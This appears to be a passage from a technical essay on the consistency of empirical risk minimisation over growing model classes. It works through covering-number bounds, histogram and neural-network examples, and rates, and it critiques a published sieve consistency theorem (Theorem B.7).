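The uniform law in the convergence theorem applies to the class $\mathcal{Q}_n$ that ERM uses at sample size $n$, so it limits how fast the classes may grow. A uniform law for each fixed class guarantees only that some growth schedule is slow enough. For each $k$, there is an $N_k$ such that, at every sample size from $N_k$ on, the gap between sample and true risk over the $k$-th class is below $1/k$ with probability at least $1-1/k$. If ERM moves to the $k$-th class only once it has $N_k$ data points, the gap over the class in use goes to zero. A faster schedule can fail, as histograms with $n^2$ cells do. Since this argument doesn't give the value of $N_k$, a usable growth condition needs a bound on the gap at a given sample size.

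### Counting the models in a finite class

Suppose that $\mathcal{Q}_n$ contains $N$ models and that every log loss lies in an interval of length $B$. The sample risk of one fixed model is an average of $n$ independent terms. By Hoeffding's inequality, it misses the true risk by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2/B^2}$. The largest gap $\Delta_n$ exceeds $t$ only if at least one of the $N$ models misses by that much, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the $N$ separate probabilities (the union bound):

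$$P(\Delta_n > t) \le 2N e^{-2nt^2/B^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Delta_n \le B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With two labels and probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, $B$ is about 4.6. For 1,000 models and 10,000 data points, the gap is below 0.106 with probability 95%. For a million models, the bound rises only to 0.136 because it depends on the logarithm of $N$.

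If $B$ stays fixed, the gap therefore goes to zero whenever $\log N = o(n)$, meaning that $(\log N)/n \to 0$. For example, the number of models may grow as fast as $e^{n^{0.9}}$. The convergence is also almost sure, because the failure probabilities have a finite sum over $n$.

### Covering an infinite class

Most classes are infinite, but a finite set of models can stand in for them. If two log-densities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, then so do the two models' sample risks, and so do their true risks. Let $N_n(\varepsilon)$ be the covering number of $\mathcal{Q}_n$, the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$, centred at members of the class, that cover it in this uniform distance. Applying the finite bound to the centres and allowing $\varepsilon$ for each of the two risks gives

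$$P(\Delta_n > t + 2\varepsilon) \le 2N_n(\varepsilon)\, e^{-2nt^2/B^2}.$$

So the uniform law holds if $\log N_n(\varepsilon) = o(n)$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

For histograms with $k$ cells and probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, the log-odds in each cell lie between $-4.6$ and $4.6$. Changing the log-odds by some amount changes the log-probabilities by at most that much. Forty-six values per cell are therefore enough for a cover of radius $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the covering number is at most $46^k$ and its logarithm is at most $3.83k$. A smaller radius changes only the factor 3.83, so the uniform law holds whenever $k/n$ goes to zero.

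The covering number can stay small even when the number of parameters is large. For example, the set of all models whose log-odds lie between $-4.6$ and $4.6$ and never have a slope above 10 is relatively compact. Finitely many balls of any given radius therefore cover it, and the number needed does not depend on $n$. A network class inside this set satisfies the condition even if it has many more parameters than there are data points. This explains the earlier result that classes within one relatively compact set may grow at any speed.

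### Chen's condition and Pollard's

The bound above needs a bounded loss. Chen gives a version for losses $\ell(\theta, Z)$ that may be unbounded, where $\theta$ is the model and $Z$ a data point. This version, labelled Condition 3.5M, has three parts:

- The data points are independent and identically distributed, and the expected value of the largest loss over the class, $\mathbb{E}[\sup_{\theta\in\Theta_n}|\ell(\theta,Z)|]$, stays bounded as $n$ grows.
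- For some $s > 0$ and some function $U$ with finite expectation, any two models in the class at distance at most $\delta$ have losses that differ by at most $\delta^s U(Z)$.
- The covering numbers satisfy $\log N(\delta^{1/s}, \Theta_n, d) = o(n)$ for every $\delta > 0$.

Log loss satisfies the middle part with $s = 1$ and $U = 1$ in the uniform distance between log-densities. The middle part fails in average total variation as the classes grow. Two models can be arbitrarily close on average and still differ by a fixed amount near any given input, so $U$ would have to be infinite. This does not prevent consistency in total variation, because the uniform law does not involve a distance between models. We can verify the law using the uniform distance and use total variation only for the identification step.

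The bound on the expected largest loss is there because one rare, huge loss can dominate a sample average. Suppose the class at sample size $n$ contains a single model, with loss $n$ on an event of probability $1/n$ and loss zero otherwise. Its covering number is 1 and its true risk is 1. But there is a probability of about 37% that the event does not occur in the sample, which makes the sample risk zero, so the gap between sample risk and true risk does not vanish. This cannot happen if the classes are nested and the expected largest loss stays bounded. The largest loss at a given data point can then only increase as the class grows, so a single function with finite expectation bounds the loss in every class.

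Chen also reports a condition, due to David Pollard, that is both necessary and sufficient when the expected largest loss is finite. The logarithm of a covering number, divided by $n$, must go to zero in probability for every radius. This covering number depends on the sample, because the distance between two models is the average absolute difference between their losses at the $n$ data points.

Pollard's condition shows that the limit on histograms is sharp. With as many cells as data points, about 63% of the cells contain data, and the loss can be set separately in each. The number of clearly different loss patterns on the sample then grows exponentially with $n$, so the condition fails. For histograms with probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, the uniform law holds if and only if $k/n$ goes to zero.

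### The range of the loss

A density floor $b$ keeps the log loss between zero and $\log(1/b)$. If the floor falls as the sample grows, the range $B_n$ grows too, and the covering argument requires

$$B_n^2 \log N_n(\varepsilon) = o(n) \quad\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

The price is small. With a floor of $1/n$, the range is about $\log n$, and the condition for histograms becomes $k(\log n)^2\log\log n = o(n)$. Chen's condition does not cover this case, because for every data point the class contains a model with loss $\log n$, so the expected largest loss is unbounded. With no floor at all, the uniform law fails even for the one-cell histogram. Models with probabilities close to zero turn any difference between the observed fraction of 1s and its expectation into an arbitrarily large gap. (Density floors also determine when closeness in other distances implies a small KL divergence,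 a separate matter from the growth of the class.)

### A histogram worked through

Let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1 and let $p(1|x) = 0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$. The probability of label 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, falls to 0.1 and returns to 0.5. The model is again a histogram, with $k$ equal bins and probabilities clipped to lie between 0.01 and 0.99. (The classes are nested if $k$ runs through the powers of 2, but the formulas below hold for any $k$.)

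When $q$ is close to $p$, the KL divergence between two distributions over two labels is approximately $(p-q)^2/(2p(1-p))$. The best constant for a bin is the average of $p$ over it. In a narrow bin $p$ is nearly a straight line with slope $p'(x)$, so its variance around that average is about $p'(x)^2/(12k^2)$. The approximation error is therefore

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{24k^2}\int_0^1 \frac{p'(x)^2}{p(1|x)\,(1-p(1|x))}\,dx = \frac{\pi^2}{15k^2} \approx \frac{0.658}{k^2}.$$

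The estimation error comes from the difference between each bin's observed fraction and its true average $p$. In a bin with $m$ data points, the expected square of this difference is about $p(1-p)/m$. Dividing by $2p(1-p)$ gives an expected KL divergence of $1/(2m)$, whatever the value of $p$. A typical bin holds $n/k$ points, so the estimation error is about $k/(2n)$.

The sum of the two errors is smallest at $k \approx 1.38\,n^{1/3}$, where it is about $1.04\,n^{-2/3}$. With 10,000 data points, the two formulas give:

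| Bins | Approximation error | Estimation error | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0066 | 0.0005 | 0.0071 |
| 30 | 0.0007 | 0.0015 | 0.0022 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |

Nearly all of the error is approximation error with ten bins and estimation error with 100. Having too few bins increases the error more than having too many by the same factor, because approximation error falls with the square of $k$, while estimation error grows only in proportion to $k$.

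The formula for the estimation error assumes that every bin holds plenty of data, which is no longer true as $k$ approaches $n$. With 10,000 bins for 10,000 points, about 37% of the bins are empty and another 37% hold a single point. In a bin with one point, the model gives probability 0.99 to that point's label, although a new label at the same input differs from it 34% of the time on average. If the model gives probability 1/2 in the empty bins, its sample risk is about 0.18 and its true risk about 1.09. Its average KL is about 0.57, more than three times the 0.177 of a model that always gives probability 1/2. These figures stay the same for any large $n$ when $k = n$, so more data does not help.

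Any $k$ that grows without limit while $k/n$ goes to zero gives consistency, but the rate of convergence varies widely. At a million data points, the best choice is about 138 bins, with an average KL of about 0.0001. Taking $k = \sqrt n$ gives 1,000 bins and an average KL of 0.0005, while $k = \log n$ gives 14 bins and 0.0034, more than thirty times the best value.

### Growth conditions for neural networks

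The same argument gives a growth condition for classifiers based on neural networks. Let the log-odds be the output of a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $r$ sigmoid units, which has $W = r(d+2)+1$ weights. As in the network sieve of Shen and colleagues, the output weights have total size at most $V$, and the weights into each hidden unit have total size at most $M$. The log-odds then lie between $-V$ and $V$, and the log loss has a range of exactly $V$. To cover the class, place a fine grid on each weight. The output changes by at most a multiple of $V$ times the total change in the weights, so the logarithm of the covering number is of order $W\log(WVM/\varepsilon)$. The uniform law therefore holds if

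$$W V^2 \log(WVM) = o(n).$$

Shen and colleagues prove consistency for regression with squared error and inputs fixed in advance, under the nearly identical condition $WV^2\log(WV) = o(n)$. They give two examples of permitted growth. If each output weight stays bounded, the total output weight $V$ grows in proportion to the number of hidden units $r$, which may be any $r = o((n/\log n)^{1/3})$. If the number of hidden units grows only as $r = \log V$, the total output weight may be any $V = o(\sqrt n/\log n)$.

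Their covering bound does not involve $M$, so it cannot be right in the uniform distance. A hidden unit with large input weights is almost a step function, and two steps at different locations are far apart in that distance, however close the locations are. The number of balls needed to cover such units grows in proportion to $M$. If $M$ grows no faster than some power of $n$, correcting the bound adds at most a factor of order $\log n$ to the condition, and both examples remain valid.

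The power of $V$ depends on the loss and on whether the inputs are fixed or random. With fixed inputs, the only random part of the squared error that depends on the network is proportional to the network's output, so its fluctuations scale with $V$. With random inputs, as in White's earlier consistency results for networks, the squared error itself varies over a range of order $V^2$, so Hoeffding's inequality gives $V^4$ instead of $V^2$. Log loss grows only linearly in the log-odds, so $V^2$ is enough even with random inputs.

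Consistency also allows faster growth than other statistical goals. Shen and colleagues show that $\sqrt n$ times the fitted network's average error over the inputs approaches a normal distribution, which makes hypothesis tests possible. The result requires $WV\log(WV)$ to grow more slowly than $n^{1/4}$, up to constants. If $V$ grows in proportion to $r$, they suggest $r = o(n^{1/8}/(\log n)^2)$.

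### From consistency to rates

The covering bound gives the right condition for consistency, but the risk decomposition still gives a very loose bound on the error, as it did for the one-cell histogram. For 30 bins and 10,000 data points, the two together guarantee only that the estimation error is below 0.92 with probability 95%, whereas its expected value is about 0.0015. In general, the estimation error shrinks like $k/n$, but the covering bound shrinks only like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

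Rate theory closes this gap by comparing each model with the truth instead of bounding each model's risk separately. One of Chen's conditions for rates is that, for models within distance $\epsilon$ of the truth, the difference between the model's loss and the truth's loss has variance of order $\epsilon^2$. For a class with $D$ parameters, the sample average of this difference then fluctuates by about $\epsilon\sqrt{D/n}$, while the true risk of a model at distance $\epsilon$ exceeds the truth's by about $\epsilon^2$. ERM is unlikely to choose a model whose excess risk is much larger than the fluctuation, so the fitted model's squared distance from the truth is at most of order $D/n$.

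Wong and Shen (1995), in *Probability Inequalities for Likelihood Ratios and Convergence Rates of Sieve MLES*, express the general rate through the Hellinger entropy $H(\epsilon)$, a logarithm of the number of small pieces needed to cover the class in Hellinger distance. The rate $\epsilon_n$ solves

$$H(\epsilon_n) = n\epsilon_n^2,$$

and under weak conditions sieve estimators nearly achieve it. If $H(\epsilon)$ is of order $D\log(1/\epsilon)$, as for a class with $D$ parameters, then $\epsilon_n^2$ is of order $D/n$ up to a logarithm. For functions on an interval with bounded slope, $H(\epsilon)$ is of order $1/\epsilon$, so $\epsilon_n^2$ is of order $n^{-2/3}$. The histogram above has the same rate.

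A theorem of Birgé and Massart (1998), in *Minimum contrast estimators on sieves*, displays the two errors separately. It applies to an estimator whose average log-likelihood is within a tolerance of order $1/n$ of the maximum over a sieve with $D$ parameters. In the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{H}^2(p,\hat q)\right] \le C\left(\alpha + \frac{LD}{n}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest KL divergence from the truth to a member of the sieve, $C$ is a numerical constant and $L$ measures how irregular the sieve is. For histograms with equal bins $L$ is bounded. If the square root of the density is Hölder continuous with exponent $a$ between 0 and 1, meaning that it changes by at most a multiple of $|x-y|^a$ between $x$ and $y$, then $\alpha$ is of order $D^{-2a}$. The best number of bins is of order $n^{1/(2a+1)}$, and the error is of order $n^{-2a/(2a+1)}$. The sine curve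 has $a = 1$, which again gives about $n^{1/3}$ bins and an error of order $n^{-2/3}$. The theorem is for ordinary densities, but it applies to this example if we treat $p(y|x)$ as a density relative to the distribution of inputs.

Both results measure the fitted model's error in Hellinger distance, averaged over the inputs. When the density has a fixed positive lower bound, they also give rates for average KL divergence, but they give no rate for the error at the worst input.

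Birgé and Massart also study histograms with movable bin edges, which help when the true density has a jump because they can isolate it. With $k$ equal bins, the bin that contains the jump contributes an error of order $1/k$, so the best possible total error is of order $n^{-1/2}$. With movable edges, Birgé and Massart obtain an error of order $(n/\log n)^{-2/3}$ for any density whose square root has bounded variation, even if it has jumps. The logarithm comes from choosing the edges from the data, and their lower bound for histograms shows that it is, in some sense, unavoidable.

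A uniform law of large numbers does not guarantee a good rate of convergence. Birgé and Massart recall from their earlier work that maximum likelihood over a class that is too large can converge more slowly than the best possible estimator, even when the likelihood ratios are uniformly bounded. So model classes can grow too fast for the best rate even if they all lie in one relatively compact set.

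The best number of bins also depends on the unknown truth, through the constant 0.658 in the example. Birgé and Massart show that, for a simpler estimator built from sines and cosines, the dimension $D$ can be chosen from the data. Their procedure computes the fit for every $D$ up to $n$, adds a penalty of $2D/n$ to its squared-error sample criterion, and picks the $D$ with the smallest total. Its error is within a constant factor of the best trade-off between approximation error and $D/n$. That factor depends on the size of the true density, but the procedure can be used without knowing how smooth the density is.

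For networks, the number of inputs matters as much as the sample size. Barron bounds the mean squared error of a network with one hidden layer of $r$ units by terms of order

$$\frac{C_f^2}{r} + \frac{rd}{n}\log n.$$

Here $C_f$ measures how much the target oscillates, using an average of the frequencies in its Fourier representation. Barron's setting includes labels 0 and 1, for which the target is the conditional probability $p(1|x)$, but the training loss is squared error, not log loss. The best number of units is of order $C_f\sqrt{n/(d\log n)}$, which gives an error of order $C_f\sqrt{(d/n)\log n}$.

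Apart from a logarithmic factor, this error falls as $n^{-1/2}$ for any number of inputs $d$. If we know only that the target has $s$ bounded derivatives, the best achievable squared error is of order $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. With one derivative and ten inputs, this is $n^{-1/6}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as much data. At Barron's rate it takes about a hundred times as much, again ignoring the logarithm. This advantage holds only for targets with moderate $C_f$, and Barron notes that for many functions $C_f$ grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

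Shen and colleagues obtain a slightly better exponent for the same kind of target, using a sharper approximation theorem and a fixed bound on the output weights. Their squared error is of order $(n/\log n)^{-(d+1)/(2d+1)}$, so the exponent is 2/3 for one input and falls towards 1/2 as the number of inputs grows.

This small improvement can matter when the fitted function is only an intermediate step. Chen explains that the estimate of an unknown function should converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$ if we want to estimate a finite set of parameters alongside it with an error of order $n^{-1/2}$. In unsquared distance, Barron's bound is of order $(\log n/n)^{1/4}$, which is too slow by a logarithmic factor. The rate of Shen and colleagues is fast enough for any number of inputs, though only barely when there are many.

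## In which space must the fitted models stay compact?

The step from average to uniform KL requires the fitted log-densities to be relatively compact. Many consistency proofs put this requirement on the network's weights instead. For a single architecture, keeping the weights in a compact set is enough, because the log-density is a continuous function of the weights and continuous maps send compact sets to compact sets.

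The converse is false. Consider a network with two tanh units whose log-odds of label 1 are

$$g_h(x) = \frac{\tanh(x+h)-\tanh(x)}{h}.$$

As $h$ shrinks, the output weights $1/h$ and $-1/h$ grow without bound, so the weights have no convergent subsequence. But the functions converge uniformly to $1/\cosh^2 x$, with an error of at most $0.39h$. No network with two tanh units equals this limit. (In the complex plane, tanh has only simple poles, while the limit has double poles.)

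Conversely, the log-odds of a growing network can diverge while its weights stay bounded. If $r$ units each contribute $\tanh(x)$ with output weight 1, every weight is at most 1, but the log-odds are $r\tanh(x)$, which diverge as $r$ grows.

### A consistency theorem with compact parameters

Ma and colleagues require compactness in parameter space. Their Theorem B.7 concerns a version of Behavior Learning, the architecture that scores outputs with a learned utility function. In this version, under stated conditions, the predictions determine the parameters up to known symmetries. They prove that ERM over a growing sieve converges in uniform KL to any continuous, strictly positive conditional density on compact sets.

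The sieve comes from a complexity measure, such as the depth, the width or the size of the parameters. The class $\Theta_n$ contains all parameters $\theta$ with complexity at most $c_n$, and $c_n$ increases to infinity. Let $F(\theta)$ be the uniform KL from the truth to the model with parameter $\theta$. The theorem has two numbered assumptions:

- $F$ is continuous on each class $\Theta_n$, and each class is compact.
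- The fitted parameters $\hat\theta_1, \hat\theta_2, \ldots$ are relatively compact in the union of the classes. According to the theorem's wording, the uniform law of large numbers, compactness and continuity ensure this.

Let $\delta_n$ be the smallest uniform KL in $\Theta_n$, which goes to zero by the approximation theorem. The proof then has four steps:

1. By relative compactness, any subsequence of the fitted parameters has a further subsequence that converges to some $\theta_\infty$ in a class $\Theta_N$, where $N$ is finite.
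2. For the $k$-th term of this subsequence, choose a comparison model in $\Theta_N$ with uniform KL at most $\delta_N + 1/k$. The fitted model minimises the sample risk, so by the uniform law its true risk exceeds that of the comparison model by a vanishing amount at most. Its average KL is therefore at most $\delta_N$ in the limit. The proof concludes that the average KL goes to zero.
3. By continuity, the model with parameter $\theta_\infty$ has zero average KL. Since the inputs have full support, its KL is zero at every input, so $F(\theta_\infty) = 0$.
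4. By continuity of $F$, the uniform KL of the fitted models goes to $F(\theta_\infty) = 0$ along the further subsequence. Every subsequence contains one of this kind, so the convergence holds for the whole sequence.

### Why the theorem covers only exactly representable truths

The limit $\theta_\infty$ lies in $\Theta_N$, so it belongs to one finite model. The third step shows that this model has zero divergence from the truth at every input, so it equals the truth. The theorem therefore applies only when some finite model represents the truth exactly.

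For any other truth, the second assumption contradicts the conclusion. $F$ is then continuous and positive on the compact set $\Theta_N$, so it has a positive minimum there. If the uniform KL of the fitted models goes to zero, it eventually falls below this minimum, so the fitted parameters must leave $\Theta_N$. This is true for every $N$, so their complexity grows without limit. The same argument works for average KL, which ERM sends to zero if the classes grow slowly enough, so the second assumption is false in that case too.

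The running example, $p(1|x) = 0.2 + 0.6x$, is one of these truths. Its log-odds, $\log\frac{0.2+0.6x}{0.8-0.6x}$, go to infinity as $x$ approaches $4/3$. A finite model in the identifiable version combines polynomials, tanh, squares and the softplus function $\log(1+e^t)$, which are all finite and analytic on the whole real line, so the model's log-odds are too. If the model equalled the truth for $x$ between 0 and 1, their log-odds would also agree up to $4/3$, because both are analytic. But the model's log-odds are finite at $4/3$, so no finite model equals the truth.

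The proof in function space has no such difficulty, because it allows the limit to lie outside every class. Suppose the sieve consists of polynomial log-odds of increasing degree. With $u = x - \tfrac12$, the true log-odds have the power series

$$2.4u + 1.152u^3 + 0.995u^5 + \cdots,$$

which converges uniformly over the inputs. Its partial sums form a relatively compact set of functions, but their degree goes to infinity and their limit is not a polynomial.

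The theorem's remark is also incorrect, because compactness and the uniform law do not ensure the second assumption. Even if each class is compact, the fitted parameters may not stay in one bounded set as the classes grow. If the classes grow too fast, this can happen even when the truth is exactly representable, because ERM may select a much larger model that nearly memorises the sample.

### Smaller gaps in the proof

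The second step bounds the limiting average KL by $\delta_N$, the approximation error at a fixed level, and then sets this bound to zero. But $\delta_N$ is positive if no model in $\Theta_N$ equals the truth. Letting the comparison level grow fixes this. The class in use eventually contains each $\Theta_N$, so the limiting average KL is at most $\delta_N$ for every $N$, and it must be zero because $\delta_N$ goes to zero. However, the fitted models are no longer confined to $\Theta_N$, so this argument requires a uniform law over the growing classes. The theorem does not assume one, and it places no limit on how fast $c_n$ may grow.

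For continuous outputs, Ma and colleagues replace log loss with denoising score matching, which adds Gaussian noise to each observed output and fits the score, the gradient of the model's log-density with respect to the output. The proof includes a score-matching term in the risk but then drops it. This is another problem because KL doesn't control gradients, so a comparison model with small KL need not have a score-matching loss close to the minimum. For example, adding $h\sin(y/h^2)$ to a log-density changes it by at most $h$, so the KL is at most $h^2/2$, but the gradient changes by up to $1/h$. With $h = 0.1$, the KL is at most 0.005, while the mean squared change in the gradient is about 50.

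An approximation theorem that also controlled gradients would close this gap, but it would not make score matching consistent for the true density. The loss is lowest when the model's score matches that of the noisy outputs, not the original ones. For example, if the outputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, the model with the lowest loss has about half the density at the two ends that it has in the middle. Its KL divergence from the true density is about 0.012, and more data does not reduce it.

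Ma and colleagues omit the proof of the approximation theorem for the identifiable version, on the grounds that the construction for the general architecture carries over with only notational changes. This step needs some care, because that construction uses hidden units whose inputs are affine in $x$ and $y$. The identifiable version excludes every term that does not involve $y$, so an affine input loses its dependence on $x$, and a model with only affine features cannot depend on $x$ at all. Product terms solve the problem for two labels. A unit $\tanh(y(a+bx))$ equals $\tanh(a+bx)$ at label 1 and zero at label 0, so the log-odds are again an ordinary tanh network in $x$.

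### What survives

Theorem B.7 is correct under log loss when a finite model represents the truth exactly and the fitted parameters stay in one compact class. In that case, it adds little to a consistency theorem for a fixed class, such as Newey and McFadden's, which the paper restates.

For every other continuous, strictly positive truth, the risk decomposition still gives convergence in average KL under log loss, provided the uniform law holds over the growing classes. Convergence in uniform KL requires something more, which compactness of the log-densities can supply.

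### Bounding smoothness instead of weights

The solution is to limit how rough the fitted functions can be and leave the weights unconstrained. This relies on the Arzelà-Ascoli theorem, by which a set of continuous functions on a compact domain is relatively compact under uniform convergence exactly when the functions are equicontinuous and uniformly bounded.

These two conditions are enough for any sequence of the functions to have a uniformly convergent subsequence. We can choose a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the domain. The values of the functions at the first point are bounded, so some subsequence converges there. A further subsequence also converges at the second point, and so on. The first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on form a sequence that converges at all the chosen points. By equicontinuity, the values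 at finitely many of these points determine the functions on the whole domain to within any given error, so the convergence is uniform.

In the running example, the true log-odds lie between $-1.39$ and $1.39$, and their slope is at most 3.75. Let $\mathcal{Q}_n$ consist of all tanh networks with at most $n$ hidden units whose log-odds lie between $-4.6$ and $4.6$ and have a slope of at most 10. The weights themselves have no bound. This sieve satisfies the assumptions of the convergence theorem:

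- Tanh networks can approximate a smooth function and its slope at the same time. Since the truth is well within both limits, the approximating networks eventually satisfy them too.
- By the Arzelà-Ascoli theorem, all the classes lie in one relatively compact set of log-densities, so the uniform law holds at any speed of growth.
- The fitted log-densities belong to the same set, so they are relatively compact.

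The inputs have full support and near-minimisers always exist, so the uniform KL goes to zero. The proof still holds if the weights go to infinity, as they do for the cancelling pair of tanh units.

The drawback is that the smoothness bound must be chosen in advance. If the true function is steeper than the bound allows, the approximation error never vanishes. If the bound rises with the sample size, the Arzelà-Ascoli theorem no longer applies to the whole sequence, and the proof instead requires comparing the errors with Chen's identification factor.

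This approach is common in econometrics. Gallant and Nychka (1987), in *Semi-Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, estimate an unknown density by maximum likelihood over a sieve of Hermite series. Each member is a squared polynomial times a normal density, with coefficients chosen so that it integrates to one and has mean zero. The series gets longer as the sample grows, by a rule that may depend on the data. They show that the method consistently estimates the model's parameters and nearly all aspects of the density. A chapter in *Volume I of Advances in Econometrics. Fifth World Congress* likewise treats the nonlinear least squares estimator as a point in a function space instead of a finite list of parameters.

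Gallant and Nychka's consistency argument uses two norms, as *Estimation in a Generalization of Bivariate Probit Models with Dummy Endogenous Regressors* (2018) explains. A strong norm controls the smoothness of the functions, and a weaker consistency norm measures how far the estimate is from the truth. Two norms help because a closed and bounded set of functions need not be compact. For example, the functions $\sin x, \sin 2x, \sin 3x, \ldots$ can all satisfy a bound on size, but only finitely many can satisfy a bound on slope.

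The strong norm is typically a Hölder norm, which measures a function's values, its derivatives up to some order and how fast the last derivative changes. A Hölder ball is the set of functions whose Hölder norm is below a fixed bound. *Uniformly Consistent Semi-nonparametric Demand Estimation with Micro-Data* (2026) uses the Arzelà-Ascoli theorem to show that Hölder balls on compact domains are relatively compact under uniform convergence. Its parameter spaces are closed subsets of these balls, so they are compact and contain their limits.

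Smoothness alone does not guarantee compactness when the domain is unbounded. For example, if a smooth bump of fixed shape is centred at 1, then at 2, then at 3 and so on, no subsequence converges uniformly. *Inference on Time Series Nonparametric Conditional Moment Restrictions Using General Sieves* (2023) uses a weighted distance that gives less weight to points far from the origin. The functions may still grow in the tails, but more slowly than the weight shrinks. Following Gallant and Nychka, the paper concludes that the closure of a suitably weighted Hölder ball is compact in the weighted distance. Under such a distance, the moving bump converges to zero. Consistency in this distance is weaker than uniform consistency, because large errors far from the origin add little to the distance.

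*Regressions with Berkson errors in covariates* (2013) also builds a compact set from bounds on the size and slope of functions, and remarks that the compactness requirement seems to have little impact in practice. This may be true of short series fitted to smooth data. In classification, though, there may be no minimiser without the bound.

### How minimisers escape

Logistic regression gives the simplest example. Suppose the sample has two points, $x = 0.2$ with label 0 and $x = 0.8$ with label 1, and let the log-odds be $a(x - \tfrac12)$. The loss at each point is $\log(1+e^{-0.3a})$, which is 0.049 at $a = 10$, 0.0025 at $a = 20$ and 0.000006 at $a = 40$. The sample risk approaches zero as $a$ grows but never reaches it, so no value of $a$ minimises the risk.

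The same happens whenever a line, or a plane in higher dimensions, separates the two labels perfectly, because multiplying the log-odds by an ever larger constant then drives every loss towards zero. Labels overlap if no plane separates them even when points on the plane count as correct. In that case, growing the weights in any direction that changes the predictions increases the loss on some misclassified point, so a minimiser exists.

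How often a sample is separable depends on the number of inputs. Suppose the labels are independent coin flips and the separating plane must pass through the origin. By Cover's counting theorem, $n$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions are separable with probability

$$2^{1-n}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This is the probability of fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin, and it equals 1/2 when $d = n/2$. With 1,000 data points, separation is almost impossible at 400 dimensions and almost certain at 600. Labels that depend on the inputs are easier to separate, so the minimiser can fail to exist at a lower dimension.

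In the running example there is only one input and both labels occur everywhere, so logistic regression on a large sample almost always has a minimiser. A network with enough units to classify every sampled point correctly has no minimiser if its output weights are unbounded. Bounding the weights restores the minimiser. In the two-point example, if $a$ may be at most $c_n$, the minimiser is $a = c_n$. Each class is then compact and the loss is continuous, but as $c_n$ goes to infinity the minimisers eventually leave every bounded set.

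Weights can also go to infinity when the limit is a good model. Suppose the true log-odds are $1/\cosh^2 x$ and the class contains all networks with two tanh units. The cancelling pair comes arbitrarily close to the truth, so the approximation error is zero, but no network in the class represents the truth exactly. The set of functions that these networks represent is therefore not closed. On any bounded set of weights, the average KL has a positive minimum, so if the fitted models converge to the truth, their weights must go to infinity.

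For densities, the loss can even go to minus infinity. Mallik (2026), in *Orbit-Hausdorff Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimators for the Folded Normal Model*, discusses this for mixtures of a fixed number of normal distributions. One component can be centred on a data point with its standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinking towards zero, while the others cover the rest of the data. The density at that point then grows in proportion to $1/\sigma$, so the likelihood has no maximum. Geman and Hwang's row of spikes has the same effect, but the mixture needs only a few parameters.

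Mallik restores the maximum with a penalty equal to the sum of $\mu_j^2 + (\log\sigma_j)^2$ over the components, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of component $j$. The estimator remains consistent if the penalty weight $\lambda_n$ goes to zero slowly enough that $n\lambda_n$ goes to infinity.

A rough calculation shows where this condition comes from. Let $t = \log(1/\sigma)$ for a component that collapses onto one point. The average log-likelihood gains about $t/n$, and the penalty subtracts $\lambda_n t^2$. The net gain is largest at $t = 1/(2n\lambda_n)$, which goes to zero when $n\lambda_n$ goes to infinity. So $\lambda_n$ can then go to zero and the penalty will still prevent collapse.

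### Why non-unique weights do no harm

The weights of a network are usually not unique, even when the function is. Exchanging two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit. A network with ten different tanh units in one hidden layer therefore has $10! \times 2^{10}$ equivalent weight vectors, about 3.7 billion. The fitted weights may keep jumping between these vectors as the sample grows, so they need not converge to a single point.

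Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, prove instead that the fitted weights converge to the set $\Theta_0$ of all weights for which the model equals the truth. The distance from the fitted weights to the nearest point of $\Theta_0$ goes to zero with probability one. Their theorem is for log loss with two labels. It assumes that the data points are independent and identically distributed, that the weights lie in a fixed compact set, that the loss is continuous in the weights, and that a single function with finite expectation bounds the size of the loss for all weights.

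The proof is a version of Wald's argument, and a lemma of Mallik makes its main step precise. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, let $\eta$ be the difference between the minimum true risk and the lowest true risk among weights at distance $\varepsilon$ or more from $\Theta_0$. Compactness and continuity make $\eta$ positive. Suppose the sample risk is within $\eta/3$ of the true risk everywhere. Then on $\Theta_0$ the sample risk is at most $\eta/3$ above the minimum true risk, and at distance $\varepsilon$ or more from $\Theta_0$ it is at least $2\eta/3$ above that minimum. Every minimiser of the sample risk is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $\Theta_0$.

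The fitted weights need not come close to every part of $\Theta_0$. Mallik notes that when $\Theta_0$ has several separate parts, small fluctuations in the sample can favour just one of them. This does not affect the predictions, because all weights in $\Theta_0$ give the same conditional distribution. If the inputs are bounded, the log-densities converge uniformly even while the weights keep jumping between parts.

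Majumdar and colleagues check the conditions on the loss for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. For the first two, the bound on the loss grows with the size of the input, so the inputs must have finite expected size. Transformers need no such condition, because each block ends with layer normalisation, which rescales its output to a bounded size.

Their theorem still requires $\Theta_0$ to be non-empty, so like Theorem B.7 it covers only truths that some network in the class represents exactly. Convergence to a set handles the symmetries of the weights but not weights that diverge to infinity. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that compactness may fail for unconstrained gradient descent. They suggest that weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, or projecting the weights back to a bounded set restores compactness in practice.

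Another way to handle symmetries is to treat equivalent parameters as a single point. Mallik does this for the folded normal distribution, the distribution of the absolute value of a normal variable. Means of $\mu$ and $-\mu$ give the same density, so the distance from an estimate to the truth is its distance to the nearer of the two.

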